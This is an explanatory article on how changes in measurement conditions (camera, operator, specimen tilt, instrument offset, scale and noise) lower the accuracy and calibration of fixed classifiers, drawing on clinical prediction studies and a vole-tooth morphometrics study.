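# Classifier accuracy under changed measurement conditions, and how overfitting and collinearity make the loss worse

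## Classifiers, accuracy estimates and measurement conditions

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a new case to a class, such as a tooth to a species or a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". Its inputs are measurements, which depend on the instrument and its settings, how the object was positioned, the operator and the protocol, together called the measurement conditions. A measurement shift is a difference in these conditions between the training data and new data. In medical imaging it is usually called acquisition shift. After such a shift, a classifier's accuracy can fall well below the estimate its developers made from the original sample.

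Voles are small rodents whose fossils help palaeontologists to date a site, but their species are hard to tell apart. Fox, Veneracion and Blois (2020), in *Are geometric morphometric analyses replicable?*, trained classifiers on the lower first molars of 247 museum specimens from five North American species. They had two sets of photographs of these teeth, one from a Nikon camera and one from a Dino-Lite digital microscope. They used the classifiers to identify 31 fossil molars from Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, photographed only with the Dino-Lite. Switching the training photographs from one device to the other changed the predicted species of 32.7% of the fossils on average, about ten teeth. Some of this change was not due to the device, since 22.6% of predictions changed when the same person marked up the same training photographs a second time. Nobody knows which species the fossils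 belong to, so the percentages measure disagreement rather than error.

The inputs were landmarks, points that an observer marks at the same anatomical position on every specimen and records as coordinates. Raw coordinates also depend on where the tooth lay in the frame, and Procrustes alignment removes that effect. In the usual version, which Mitteroecker and Schaefer (2022) describe in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, the software moves every configuration to a common centre, scales it to a common size and rotates it until the summed squared differences from the sample average are as small as possible, leaving only shape. A flat image with 21 landmarks gives 42 coordinates, but only 38 can vary independently, because alignment removes two degrees of freedom for position, one for scale and one for rotation. Alignment cannot correct for a tooth tilted towards the lens or for lens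 distortion, because both change the landmarks' positions relative to one another. Discarding size can also lower accuracy. In a sample of 200 adolescent faces, Mitteroecker and Schaefer classified sex correctly in 81% of cases from shape alone and in 87% with size included.

### Linear classifiers

Fox and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, described a function of several measurements, "linear in the observations", that separates chosen classes better than any other linear function. LDA multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a cut-off. For two classes the weights are

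w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference between the two class means, with one entry per input. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, with each input's variance around its class mean on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of inputs off the diagonal. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference in means by that input's variance, so a given difference counts for more when the input varies less within classes. The inverse of Σ also accounts for the covariances when inputs are correlated.

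An example with two inputs shows the effect of the correction. Within each class, both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The class means are 2 apart on the first input and equal on the second. The formula gives weights of 2.67 and −1.33. The second input is useless alone, but it shares some of the first input's random variation, so subtracting it cancels part of that variation. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) defines the Mahalanobis separation as Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With normally distributed inputs and equally common classes, the expected accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first input alone has Δ = 2 and an accuracy of 84%. Both together have Δ = 2.31 and an accuracy of 88%, a gain of four points that comes entirely from the correlation.

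The full LDA score for a case x is

s = wᵀ(x − m) + log(π₁/π₂)

where m is the point midway between the class means and π₁ and π₂ are the proportions of the two classes. A positive score puts the case in class 1. If the inputs really are normal with the same covariance in both classes, s is the logarithm of the odds of class 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is its probability. In practice nobody knows Σ or δ, and the analyst has to estimate both from the sample.

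Logistic regression also treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. But it directly chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed. According to *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025), LDA can exploit the shared covariance when the normal model is correct, while logistic regression can be more flexible when it is wrong. The difference matters less after training, because both methods apply fixed weights to new inputs, whichever instrument produced them.

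A neural network stacks weighted sums in layers, with a non-linear function between the layers, so it can draw curved boundaries and work directly on the pixels of an image. Its weights can't be interpreted as simply as those of a linear model, where each weight is the change in the output per unit change in one input with the others held fixed. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) draw this contrast in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*.

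### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier puts in the right class. It is the easiest measure to understand, but it can mislead because it depends on how common each class is. In one of the datasets in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 447 of 449 masses were malignant, so a classifier that called every mass malignant would be 99.6% accurate on that dataset without using the images.

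Accuracy also depends on the decision threshold, the probability at or above which a case counts as positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. The threshold reflects a judgement about harms, but plain accuracy counts a needless operation and a missed cancer as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues therefore classify accuracy as an "improper" measure at most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the right ones.

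The AUC, or c-statistic, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. Since only the order of the scores matters, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so none would be sent for advanced surgery, and accuracy at that threshold would drop to 51%, the share of women with benign tumours.

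Dividing every predicted probability by 100 ruins calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 0.4 have the condition. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) defines the calibration slope, a common summary of calibration. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The distinction between calibration and AUC matters for measurement shift, because a new instrument that moves all scores by the same amount worsens the calibration and the classifications but leaves the AUC unchanged.

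### Where the accuracy figure comes from

The simplest way to estimate a classifier's accuracy is to run it on its own training cases. This estimate is usually too high because of overfitting, in which the classifier fits accidental features of the sample as well as real ones. Across nine versions of the vole data, the error on the training teeth ranged from 2.8% to 20.6%. When Fox and colleagues tested each tooth with a classifier that had not used it, the error ranged from 13.8% to 38.1%. The training estimate also varies widely between small samples. Collins and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a trial with 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models of death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were noise. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815, but in small samples the AUC on the training cases ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The training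 estimate becomes reliable only in a very large sample, and then only for cases like those in the sample.

Cross-validation estimates accuracy by dividing the cases into groups, usually five or ten, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this until every group has served once as the test. Fox and colleagues left out one tooth at a time. If the analyst repeats every step of model building in each round, including any selection of variables, cross-validation largely removes the upward bias in the training accuracy and shows how well the procedure should work on new cases from the same population. A single random split into a training half and a test half estimates the same quantity less efficiently. Researchers sometimes present such a split as a test on independent data, but the two halves differ only by chance, and Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent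 reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, call it "a weak and inefficient form of internal validation".

External validation tests a finished classifier on data collected elsewhere or by other means. It can reveal failures that resampling the original data would not, and Collins and colleagues list unstandardised measurement among the reasons why performance changes. Debray and colleagues also use the term for tests on a later sample that the same investigators collected with the same measurements, but such tests do not show how the classifier would perform on a new scanner. A poor result is also hard to attribute to one cause, because patients, equipment and diagnostic habits tend to change together from one hospital to the next. A good result applies only to the setting where the classifier was tested, and Collins and colleagues write that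 a model "can never be proven to be always valid".

Cross-validation that leaves out a whole hospital or region at a time falls between the two. A British model for predicting deterioration in Covid-19 patients was tested this way on 74,944 adults from nine regions, and its AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever region was held out. So a change of place need not make a model worse, at least at ranking patients.

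### Kinds of distribution shift

Measurement shift is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distributions of the training data and new data. The classifier has to learn P(y|x), the probability of each class y given the inputs x.

The distribution of the inputs may change while P(y|x) stays the same. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model developed in adults and then evaluated in children. The change would not reduce accuracy if the model had captured the true relation across the whole age range. Accuracy can fall if the model is too simple or has to extrapolate to values that were rare in training.

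The proportions of the classes may change. In the breast-mass study, 36 of 78 masses in the test set from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University. If nothing else had differed, a mass to which a well-calibrated model gives a 50% probability of malignancy at Duke's proportions would have only a 29% probability at Emory's. If the new proportions are known, the LDA score is easy to correct because only the term log(π₁/π₂) has to change.

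The relation between inputs and class may also change, so that the same x implies a different probability of y. Vaccination and new variants of the virus had this effect on models that predict the course of Covid-19 from symptoms and scans at admission. Adjusting the constant generally won't fix this, so someone has to collect new labelled cases and learn the relation again.

Finally, the measurement may change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes this case with a third quantity, z, the true anatomy, of which the image x is an imperfect record. In a measurement shift, P(x|z), the way anatomy is turned into numbers, changes, while the patients and their diseases can be exactly as before. This also changes P(y|x), the relation between the classifier's inputs and the class. Suppose a new camera adds one unit to every length. A tooth that used to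 measure 10 now measures 11, so the class probability that belonged to a reading of 10 now belongs to a reading of 11, although the teeth are the same.

Real cases tend to combine several of these. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model that researchers train on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, mostly of younger men, and then use on older men in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. Wan and colleagues cite a deep vein thrombosis model built in hospital care that lost both sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it clears) in primary care. They attribute the loss to the lower proportion of patients with the disease, but at a fixed threshold a change in proportions alone would not change either figure, so the patients within each class must have differed too.

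### What cross-validation within one sample misses

Cross-validation within a single sample cannot detect a measurement shift. The held-out teeth were photographed with the same camera as the teeth used to train the rule, so any distortion peculiar to that camera affects both sets and does not lower the score. The procedure estimates accuracy over the training distribution and uses no images from the next camera. Adding more cases from the old camera would only make that estimate more precise.

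The vole results fit this. The two cameras' cross-validated error rates differed by only 5.9 percentage points on average, but the classifiers trained on their photographs disagreed on about a third of the fossils. This is not a clean demonstration, because Fox and colleagues cross-validated each classifier only on photographs from its own camera. A better test would be to train a classifier on the Nikon photographs and score it on Dino-Lite photographs of teeth whose species are known.

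A sample that mixes several cameras gives a better accuracy estimate, provided that camera and class are unrelated. If one camera took most of the images of one species, the classifier can use traces of that camera to identify the species, and the cross-validated accuracy rises when it should fall.

A change of measurement conditions can reduce accuracy because the inputs change while the weights stay fixed, so the scores shift for reasons unrelated to the class. Overfitting makes the loss worse because weights fitted to chance patterns in a small sample are often large, and a large weight magnifies a small change in its input. Collinearity, a strong linear dependence among the inputs, also makes it worse. It produces weights of opposite sign, like the 2.67 and −1.33 above, which cancel noise only while the correlation between the inputs holds. If the training data came from several sites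 (scanners, hospitals, laboratories or operators that each contributed a distinguishable batch), a classifier may also have learned to recognise the site instead of the class.

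## How offsets, scale changes and noise in the inputs affect a fixed classifier

A trained classifier has fixed weights and a fixed threshold, so the effect of a new instrument depends on how its readings differ from the old one's. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe the difference with a model from the statistics of measurement error. For a single input it is

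W = ψ + θX + ε

X is the reading under one set of measurement conditions, and W is the reading of the same thing under another. The offset ψ is a constant added to every reading, θ is a scale factor, and ε is random noise, normally distributed around zero. X is the more precise of the two readings, but it need not be the true value, which clinics can rarely measure.

Bathroom scales with a badly set zero produce an offset, because they add the same half kilogram to everyone. A blood glucose monitor from a new manufacturer can also produce an offset if its calibration differs from the old one's. Self-reported weight has a scale factor θ below 1, because people tend to understate their weight and heavier people understate it by more. Noise is the small variation between readings when the same person steps on the same scales several times. A single blood pressure reading in a busy clinic is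 noisier than the average of several readings that a research team takes under standard conditions.

Real instruments often combine offsets, scale changes and noise. In *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data*, Glehr, Kronenberg and colleagues (2026) ran blood samples on six flow cytometers, which measure the brightness of fluorescent labels on single cells. The machines differed in offset and gain (the scale factor) by amounts that varied between colour channels, and their readings drifted over the months of the study.

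ψ, θ and the amount of noise can also differ between people who have a condition and people who do not, which statisticians call differential error. If a study asks about past habits after the diagnosis, people with the disease may remember more than people without it. A classifier can even cause differential error once doctors start to use it. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a model developed on self-reported weight. Doctors who know that weight matters may put the patients they suspect of the disease on the scales, and go on taking everyone else's word for it.

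### A worked example

Suppose that an input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in the negative class and 2 in the positive class, that its standard deviation is 1 in each, and that the classes are equally common. The best threshold is 1, midway between the means. It misclassifies 16% of readings, so accuracy is 84%. The AUC is the probability that a random positive reading is higher than a random negative one. The difference between the two readings has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

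If a new instrument adds 0.5 to every reading, the AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the readings does not change. Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, derived this result for logistic regression when the offset is the same in people with and without the disease. Accuracy falls to 81% because the class means move to 0.5 and 2.5 while the threshold stays at 1. The classifier now calls 31% of the negatives positive but misses only 7% of the positives.

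The loss here is only three points, but it grows quickly with the size of the offset. An offset of 0.25 lowers accuracy by less than one point, an offset of 1 by ten points, and an offset of 2 by 26. The loss also depends on how common the classes are. If only one case in ten is positive and the threshold stays at 1, an offset of 0.5 lowers accuracy from 84% to 72%, because most cases belong to the class that now has a higher error rate.

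A change of scale also effectively moves the threshold. A new reading W exceeds 1 whenever the old reading X exceeds (1 − ψ)/θ. If the new instrument doubles every reading, the effective threshold drops from 1 to 0.5, and the errors are the same as with an offset of 0.5. If the instrument halves every reading, the effective threshold rises to 2, half of the positives fall below it, and accuracy drops to 74%. Doubling and halving have unequal effects here only because the scale's zero is the mean of the negative class. The AUC is 0.92 in both cases.

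The effects of offset and scale on the threshold can also cancel. With ψ = −1 and θ = 2, the effective threshold is 1 again, so accuracy and AUC are unchanged. The predicted probabilities are still wrong because the classifier doubles everyone's log-odds.

Unlike offsets and scale changes, noise changes the order of the readings. If the new instrument adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the variance within each class rises from 1 to 2. Accuracy falls to Φ(1/√2), or 76%, and the AUC falls to Φ(1), or 0.84. Retraining on the noisy readings would not recover any of this loss, because the midpoint between the means is still the best threshold.

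| Change in the readings | Negatives misclassified | Positives misclassified | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Offset of 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 81% | 0.92 | 1 |
| All readings doubled | 31% | 7% | 81% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| All readings halved | 2% | 50% | 74% | 0.92 | 2 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 24% | 24% | 76% | 0.84 | 0.5 |

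Differential error can raise or lower AUC and accuracy. If the offset of 0.5 applies only to the positives, the AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.96 and accuracy from 84% to 89%. If the offset exists only because patients already knew their diagnosis, this gain will vanish when doctors use the classifier on people who have not yet been diagnosed.

### Why a change in noise spoils the probabilities

Noise lowers accuracy whether or not it was present during training, but it distorts the predicted probabilities only when the amount of noise differs between training and use. This is the main result of the 2019 paper, and it follows from the worked example.

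With one input, the LDA weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within classes. For precise readings x, the weight is 2/1 = 2, and the log-odds of the positive class are 2(x − 1). For readings w with added noise of standard deviation 1, the weight is 2/2 = 1, and the log-odds are w − 1. For a reading of 2, a classifier trained on noisy readings therefore gives a probability of 73%, while one trained on precise readings gives 88%. Among people with a noisy reading of 2, 73% are positive. The classifier trained on noisy readings is less accurate, but its probabilities are correctly closer to 50%.

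A classifier trained on precise readings computes the log-odds as 2(w − 1). If it is then used on noisy readings, the correct log-odds are w − 1, so it gives someone with a reading of 2 a probability of 88% instead of 73%. Every predicted log-odds is twice what it should be, and the calibration slope is 0.5. A classifier trained on noisy readings and used on precise ones applies a weight of 1 where the correct weight is 2. The calibration slope is then 2, and the predicted probabilities are too close to 50%.

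In this example, the wrong weight does no further harm to accuracy at a 50% threshold, because both formulas give log-odds of zero at a reading of 1, but it does harm at other thresholds. Suppose doctors investigate everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. With the weight carried over from precise readings, a patient with a predicted risk of exactly 10% has an actual risk of 25%. The doctors miss 7% of the positives, compared with 1% if the classifier used the right weight for the noisy readings.

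The example extends to a general formula. Let X have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, let the training readings be X plus noise with standard deviation σ₁, and let the new readings be ψ + θX plus noise with standard deviation σ₂. Dividing the correct weight for the new readings by the weight carried over from training gives

calibration slope = θ(1 + σ₁²) / (θ² + σ₂²)

The offset ψ does not appear because it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, but it still makes the predicted probabilities wrong. In the worked example, an offset of 0.5 adds 1 to the log-odds, so a person whose risk is 50% gets a prediction of 73%.

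Luijken and colleagues make the same argument for logistic regression without assuming normally distributed classes. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on its own training data, however bad the measurements are, because the fitting adapts the weights to them. Earlier researchers concluded that measurement error leaves calibration intact, but they fitted and assessed their models on the same readings. In a real external validation, the model is fitted to one kind of measurement and applied to another.

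Luijken and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated population of a million, changing only how the input was measured. When the new readings had double or half the variance of the training readings, refitting the model gave a calibration slope of 1. Keeping the old model gave a slope below 1 for the noisier readings and above 1 for the more precise ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, hardly differed between the refitted and old models, so anyone monitoring only that score would have missed the miscalibration.

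As long as measurement error stays the same, a model can predict well without estimating the true effect of each input, which is why many researchers think the error does not matter for prediction. Under the same condition, correcting the weights to reflect the true values would make predictions worse. In the worked example, the corrected weight would be 2, which is wrong if the readings will still be noisy.

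### The 2019 simulations

To see how large these effects are in samples of realistic size, Luijken and colleagues simulated 432 scenarios. In each, they fitted a logistic regression with one or two inputs to a training sample of 2,000 cases, about half of them positive, tested it on a new sample of 2,000, and repeated this 10,000 times. The true input had a standard deviation of 1, and the noise added to it at training had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2. The new readings had noise at one of the same three levels, an offset of 0 or 0.25, and a scale factor of 0.5, 1 or 2. They avoided smaller samples because overfitting also distorts the slope, and its effect would have been hard to separate from that of measurement.

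When a classifier with one input was tested on noisier readings, its AUC fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, and its calibration slope was between 0.25 and 0.43. Changes in scale account for most of the spread. With no change of scale, the AUC fell to 0.66 and the slope to 0.38. Halving the scale lowered the AUC to 0.59, because the differences between people shrank while the noise stayed the same size. Doubling the scale made those differences larger relative to the noise, and the AUC fell only to 0.73.

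With more precise readings at the test stage, the model ranked people better than it had in training (the AUC rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78), but its probabilities were far too close to the average (the calibration slope was between 2.2 and 3.2). With a slope of 3, a person whom the model gives a 60% risk should have been given 77%.

When the noise was the same at both stages and the scale did not change, the AUC stayed at 0.70 and the slope at 1.00. Doubling the scale with unchanged noise gave a slope of 0.96, but each of these figures pools three noise levels. For the doubled scale, the formula above gives slopes of 0.59, 0.80 and 1.25 for noise of 0.5, 1 and 2. The pooled slope of 0.96 therefore probably hides predictions that were too extreme at low noise and not extreme enough at high noise.

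The offset of 0.25 had no visible effect on the AUC and almost none on the slope, but it raised all the predictions. The predicted odds were about 25% too high when the training readings were the more precise ones, and about 9% too high when they were the noisier ones. A model trained on noisy readings has a smaller weight, so the same offset changes its predictions less.

In the 54 scenarios with differential error, changing the amount of noise in one class was enough to spoil the calibration. In one case, Luijken and colleagues trained a model on readings that were noisier in the positive class. Its AUC rose from 0.66 in training to 0.71 when the noise was equal in both classes, but its calibration slope was then 1.86.

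Models with two inputs showed a weaker form of the same pattern, and they did better when one of the inputs was still measured in the original way. Whether the correlation between the inputs was 0, 0.5 or 0.9 made little difference. But the correlation was the same in the training and test data, so the simulations do not show what happens when it changes.

### The same patients measured in two ways

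Real datasets rarely contain the same input measured in two ways for the same people. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, found three that did, on ovarian tumours, inherited bowel cancer and early pregnancy. They trained models on one measurement and tested them on the other in the same patients. Across nine comparisons, each run in both directions, the calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67 and the change in AUC from −0.08 to +0.08.

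All four of those extremes come from one comparison, between serum and urine readings of the pregnancy hormone hCG in only 75 women. The 95% interval for the slope of 0.50 runs from 0.22 to 0.91. In the other eight comparisons, the AUC changed by at most 0.014 and the slopes were between 0.71 and 1.08. Measurement shifts in a well-run clinic may therefore harm performance much less than the simulations suggest, at least when only one input changes.

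The hCG comparison agrees with the theory. A model trained on serum had an AUC of 0.90 on serum and about 0.82 on urine. A model trained and tested on urine reached 0.81, so the loss in ranking came from the urine readings themselves, and new weights would not have restored it. A model trained on urine ranked the women better when given serum readings, with an AUC 0.08 higher. But its overall accuracy, measured by a rescaled Brier score, got worse because it greatly underestimated the average probability of a continuing pregnancy. The estimated loss of accuracy is imprecise, and its interval includes no change. Still, the result fits the warning in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) that better measurements can make a model's performance worse.

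The ovarian model caps the diameter of a tumour's solid part at 50 mm. Leaving out this cap at the test stage had the biggest effect that Luijken and colleagues found among the larger datasets. The slope fell to 0.71, although the AUC fell by less than 0.01. Using a tumour's mean diameter instead of its maximum lowered the average reading from 82 to 69 mm but left the slope at 1.00. The effects were larger for inputs that were strongly associated with the outcome, and for inputs whose two versions agreed less well. Shrinking the weights with a penalty, a common remedy for overfitting, did not help.

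### Self-reported weight and diabetes risk

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and many models use self-reported values for both. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, took a model of ten-year diabetes risk based on an Ontario health survey. They kept its coefficients fixed and added errors to height and weight in simulated populations of 9,177 men and 10,618 women.

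When all the men understated their weight by 3 kg, the average predicted risk fell by 1.4 percentage points (the actual incidence was 9.2%). The model then passed a standard calibration test in only 7% of the simulations, compared with 97% without the error. The AUC changed by 0.01 at most. Random error mainly affected the AUC, which fell in the worst case from 0.69 to 0.55 in men and from 0.72 to 0.63 in women. The drop was less than 0.02 when at least 80% of the variation in reported height and weight reflected real differences between people.

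Noise in the inputs can by itself make a model overestimate the risk of a rare disease. In Rosella and colleagues' study, random error raised the average predicted risk by up to one percentage point, although they had expected no change. This happens because the logistic curve gets steeper as risk rises toward 50%. For a person with a true risk of 5%, noise that raises the log-odds by 1 gives a prediction of 12.5% and noise that lowers them by 1 gives 1.9%, for an average of 7.2%. The 2019 simulations showed no such bias, presumably because about half of the cases were positive, and errors in the two directions balance around 50%.

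Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, extended the work to models that predict whether an event will happen by a given time. They simulated 162 scenarios of a million people each. The AUC fell from 0.74 when the measurements matched to as low as 0.58 when they did not. In the worst scenarios, the model did worse than giving everyone the average risk.

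They also proposed a way to estimate the damage before anyone uses a model in practice. The analyst picks an input that clinics will probably measure differently, searches the literature for plausible values of ψ, θ and the noise, applies them to the validation data, and recomputes the model's performance. They demonstrated this with a published model that predicts six-year diabetes risk from age, BMI, triglycerides and fasting glucose. The validation data covered 15,464 people from a hospital's medical examination programme, where staff had probably measured height and weight. The model predicted about twice as many cases as occurred in this dataset, so they first adjusted its baseline risk.

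They then simulated a switch to self-reported BMI, with an offset between −1 and 0, a scale factor between 0.9 and 1, and noise of up to 1.5 units. The AUC and overall accuracy barely changed, but they report that the predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high in the extreme cases. This direction is puzzling, because at the extreme of these ranges a BMI of 25 becomes 21.5, which should lower the predicted risk, as under-reporting did in the simulations of Rosella and colleagues. Noise raises the average predicted risk, but probably not by enough to outweigh a fall of that size. The average predicted risk was only around 1%, however, and Luijken and colleagues thought it unlikely that any clinical decision would change.

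### Limits of the model

The error model assumes that the new reading is a straight-line function of the old one plus normal noise, but many measurement shifts do not fit this. The forgotten 50 mm cap changes only the readings of large tumours. An offset and a scale factor also cannot describe errors in a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient uses hormonal therapy. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, about 40 clinicians recorded this for women with ovarian tumours. The percentage recorded as users varied between clinicians from roughly 0 to 20%, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about the definition.

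A linear error can also stop being linear before it reaches the classifier. Glehr and colleagues sorted cells into groups and gave their classifiers the proportion of cells in each group, rather than the brightness of each cell. A small offset in brightness moves cells from one group to another, and can empty one group and fill the next. For blood samples run on two machines, the size of some groups differed more than 25-fold before any correction.

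The simulations also used only one or two inputs and large samples, while a landmark dataset may have dozens of inputs and a hundred specimens. A linear classifier multiplies each input's offset by its weight and adds the results, so offsets in several inputs can cancel or accumulate. In the earlier LDA example, the weights were 2.67 and −1.33. If a new instrument adds 0.5 to both inputs, the log-odds rise by 0.67. If it adds 0.5 to the first and subtracts 0.5 from the second, they rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven.

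An analyst can't estimate ψ, θ and the noise from a new dataset alone. A wider spread of readings could come from a noisier instrument or more varied patients, and the two look the same in the model's predictions. To tell them apart, the analyst needs readings of the same people or specimens under both sets of conditions.

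## Imaging, specimen position and operators in landmark data

Landmark data are well suited to testing how measurement conditions affect a classifier. A museum specimen does not change between visits, so a researcher can photograph it twice, or mark the landmarks on the same photograph twice, and attribute any difference in the coordinates to measurement. The researcher can then check whether that difference changes the predicted class.

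### From the specimen to the class label

The first source of error is the angle at which the specimen lies under the camera. A photograph has no depth, so a tilt distorts the outline in a way that alignment can't correct. Tilting a flat surface by 20 degrees shortens distances across the axis of the tilt by 6% and leaves distances along the axis unchanged. Points at different heights also move relative to one another, so a cusp 1 mm above its neighbour shifts by about 0.34 mm. If every specimen lies at the same angle, the distortion is similar for all of them and does little harm within the sample. Palaeontologists often can't arrange this, because they compare museum teeth still set in the jaw with loose fossil teeth.

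The camera adds error to landmark data. Lenses distort an image most near its edges, by an amount that depends on the lens and its distance from the object. A low-resolution sensor can blur the features that mark a landmark's position.

An operator then places the landmarks. Some of the error at this step varies randomly from one specimen to the next, and some comes from the operator's habits. For example, an operator who sees the widest point of a ridge slightly further back than a colleague does will place it further back on every specimen. In the error model, the random error is the noise ε and the habitual error is an offset ψ, with a separate value for each coordinate.

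Alignment spreads these errors to other landmarks. If an operator misplaces one of 21 landmarks by 0.21 mm, the centre of the configuration moves by 0.01 mm, so centring shifts the other 20 landmarks by 0.01 mm in the opposite direction. Rescaling and rotation move them a little more. Morphometricians call this the Pinocchio effect, because lengthening only the nose would make the whole face seem to have changed. Fox and colleagues suspect that it harms classifiers in particular, because it spreads error from unreliable landmarks to the reliable ones that best separate the groups.

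Finally, the classifier computes a score from the coordinates, and the offsets shift that score by their weighted sum. Even offsets at right angles to the difference between the classes can reduce accuracy. In the earlier two-input example, the class means differ only on the first input, but an offset of 0.5 on the second input alone lowers the log-odds by 0.67, because that input has a weight of −1.33.

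### Nine versions of the same vole teeth

Fox and colleagues made nine landmark datasets from their 247 vole molars. They had Nikon photographs from an earlier study and took new ones with the Dino-Lite, matching the original angles as closely as they could. Two operators, one experienced and one new to the method, each placed the 21 landmarks on both sets of photographs and repeated the work at least a week later, which gave eight datasets. For the ninth, the researchers tilted each tooth haphazardly before photographing it with the Dino-Lite, and the experienced operator placed the landmarks. These tilts were probably larger than a careful study would allow, because the aim was to find out how much harm the error could do.

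The experienced operator's first session with the Dino-Lite photographs gave the lowest of the nine cross-validated error rates, 13.8%, and the new operator's second session with the same photographs gave the highest, 38.1%. Guessing among the five species would be wrong about 80% of the time.

Fox and colleagues compared 22 pairs of datasets to separate the sources of error. For each pair, they calculated how much of the variation in shape came from the difference between the two datasets, how much the cross-validated error changed, and how many of the 31 fossils were assigned to a different species when one dataset replaced the other as the training set.

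| What differed between the datasets | Share of shape variation | Mean change in cross-validated error | Fossils that changed species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the tooth | 20% | 18.8 points | 43.6% |
| Operator | 27% | 15.2 points | 29.5% |
| Camera | 20% | 5.9 points | 32.7% |
| Session, with the same operator | 12% | 2.7 points | 22.6% |

The 5.9 points for the camera average two opposite effects. The experienced operator did better with the Dino-Lite than with the Nikon (an average error of 15.6% against 20.2%), while the new operator did worse (36.3% against 29.2%). The effect of changing the camera therefore depended on who placed the landmarks, and a correction made for one operator might not have worked for the other.

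The amount of variation a measurement change adds is a poor predictor of how much it harms accuracy. Changing the operator altered the shapes more than tilting the teeth did, but tilting raised the error rate more. Changing the camera and tilting the teeth accounted for equal shares of the variation, yet tilting changed the error rate three times as much. Fox and colleagues explain this partly by the direction of the error, since an error that resembles the differences between species does more damage. The tilts also varied from tooth to tooth, so they acted as noise, which lowers accuracy even when the training data include it. The evidence on tilt is limited, however, because it comes from a single tilted dataset.

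The changes in cross-validated error show how well each dataset distinguishes voles, but not how well a classifier works on data from another camera or operator. The fossil results come closer to showing that. Nine classifiers were applied to the same 31 sets of landmarks, which the experienced operator had placed on Dino-Lite photographs, and only two had been trained on data from the same operator and camera without the deliberate tilt.

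Between 9.7% and 45.2% of the fossils were assigned to a different species, depending on which two training sets were compared. The smallest change was between the two training sets that matched the fossils, and the largest came from tilting the training teeth. Training sets with equal error rates could still classify the fossils differently. The experienced operator's two sessions with the Nikon photographs both gave a cross-validated error of 20.2%, but 35.5% of the fossils (11 teeth) were assigned to a different species in each session.

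Nobody knows the fossils' true species, but the disagreements still put a lower limit on the errors, because two classifiers can disagree about a tooth only if at least one is wrong. The classifiers from the experienced operator's first Dino-Lite session and second Nikon session had cross-validated errors of 13.8% and 20.2%, so they should disagree on at most 34% of teeth like those in the museum sample. They disagreed on 41.9% of the fossils, so at least one did worse on the fossils than cross-validation had suggested. The excess is only two or three teeth, which could be chance. The fossils may also be harder to identify for reasons unrelated to the camera, since most are loose teeth and all are more than 30,000 years old.

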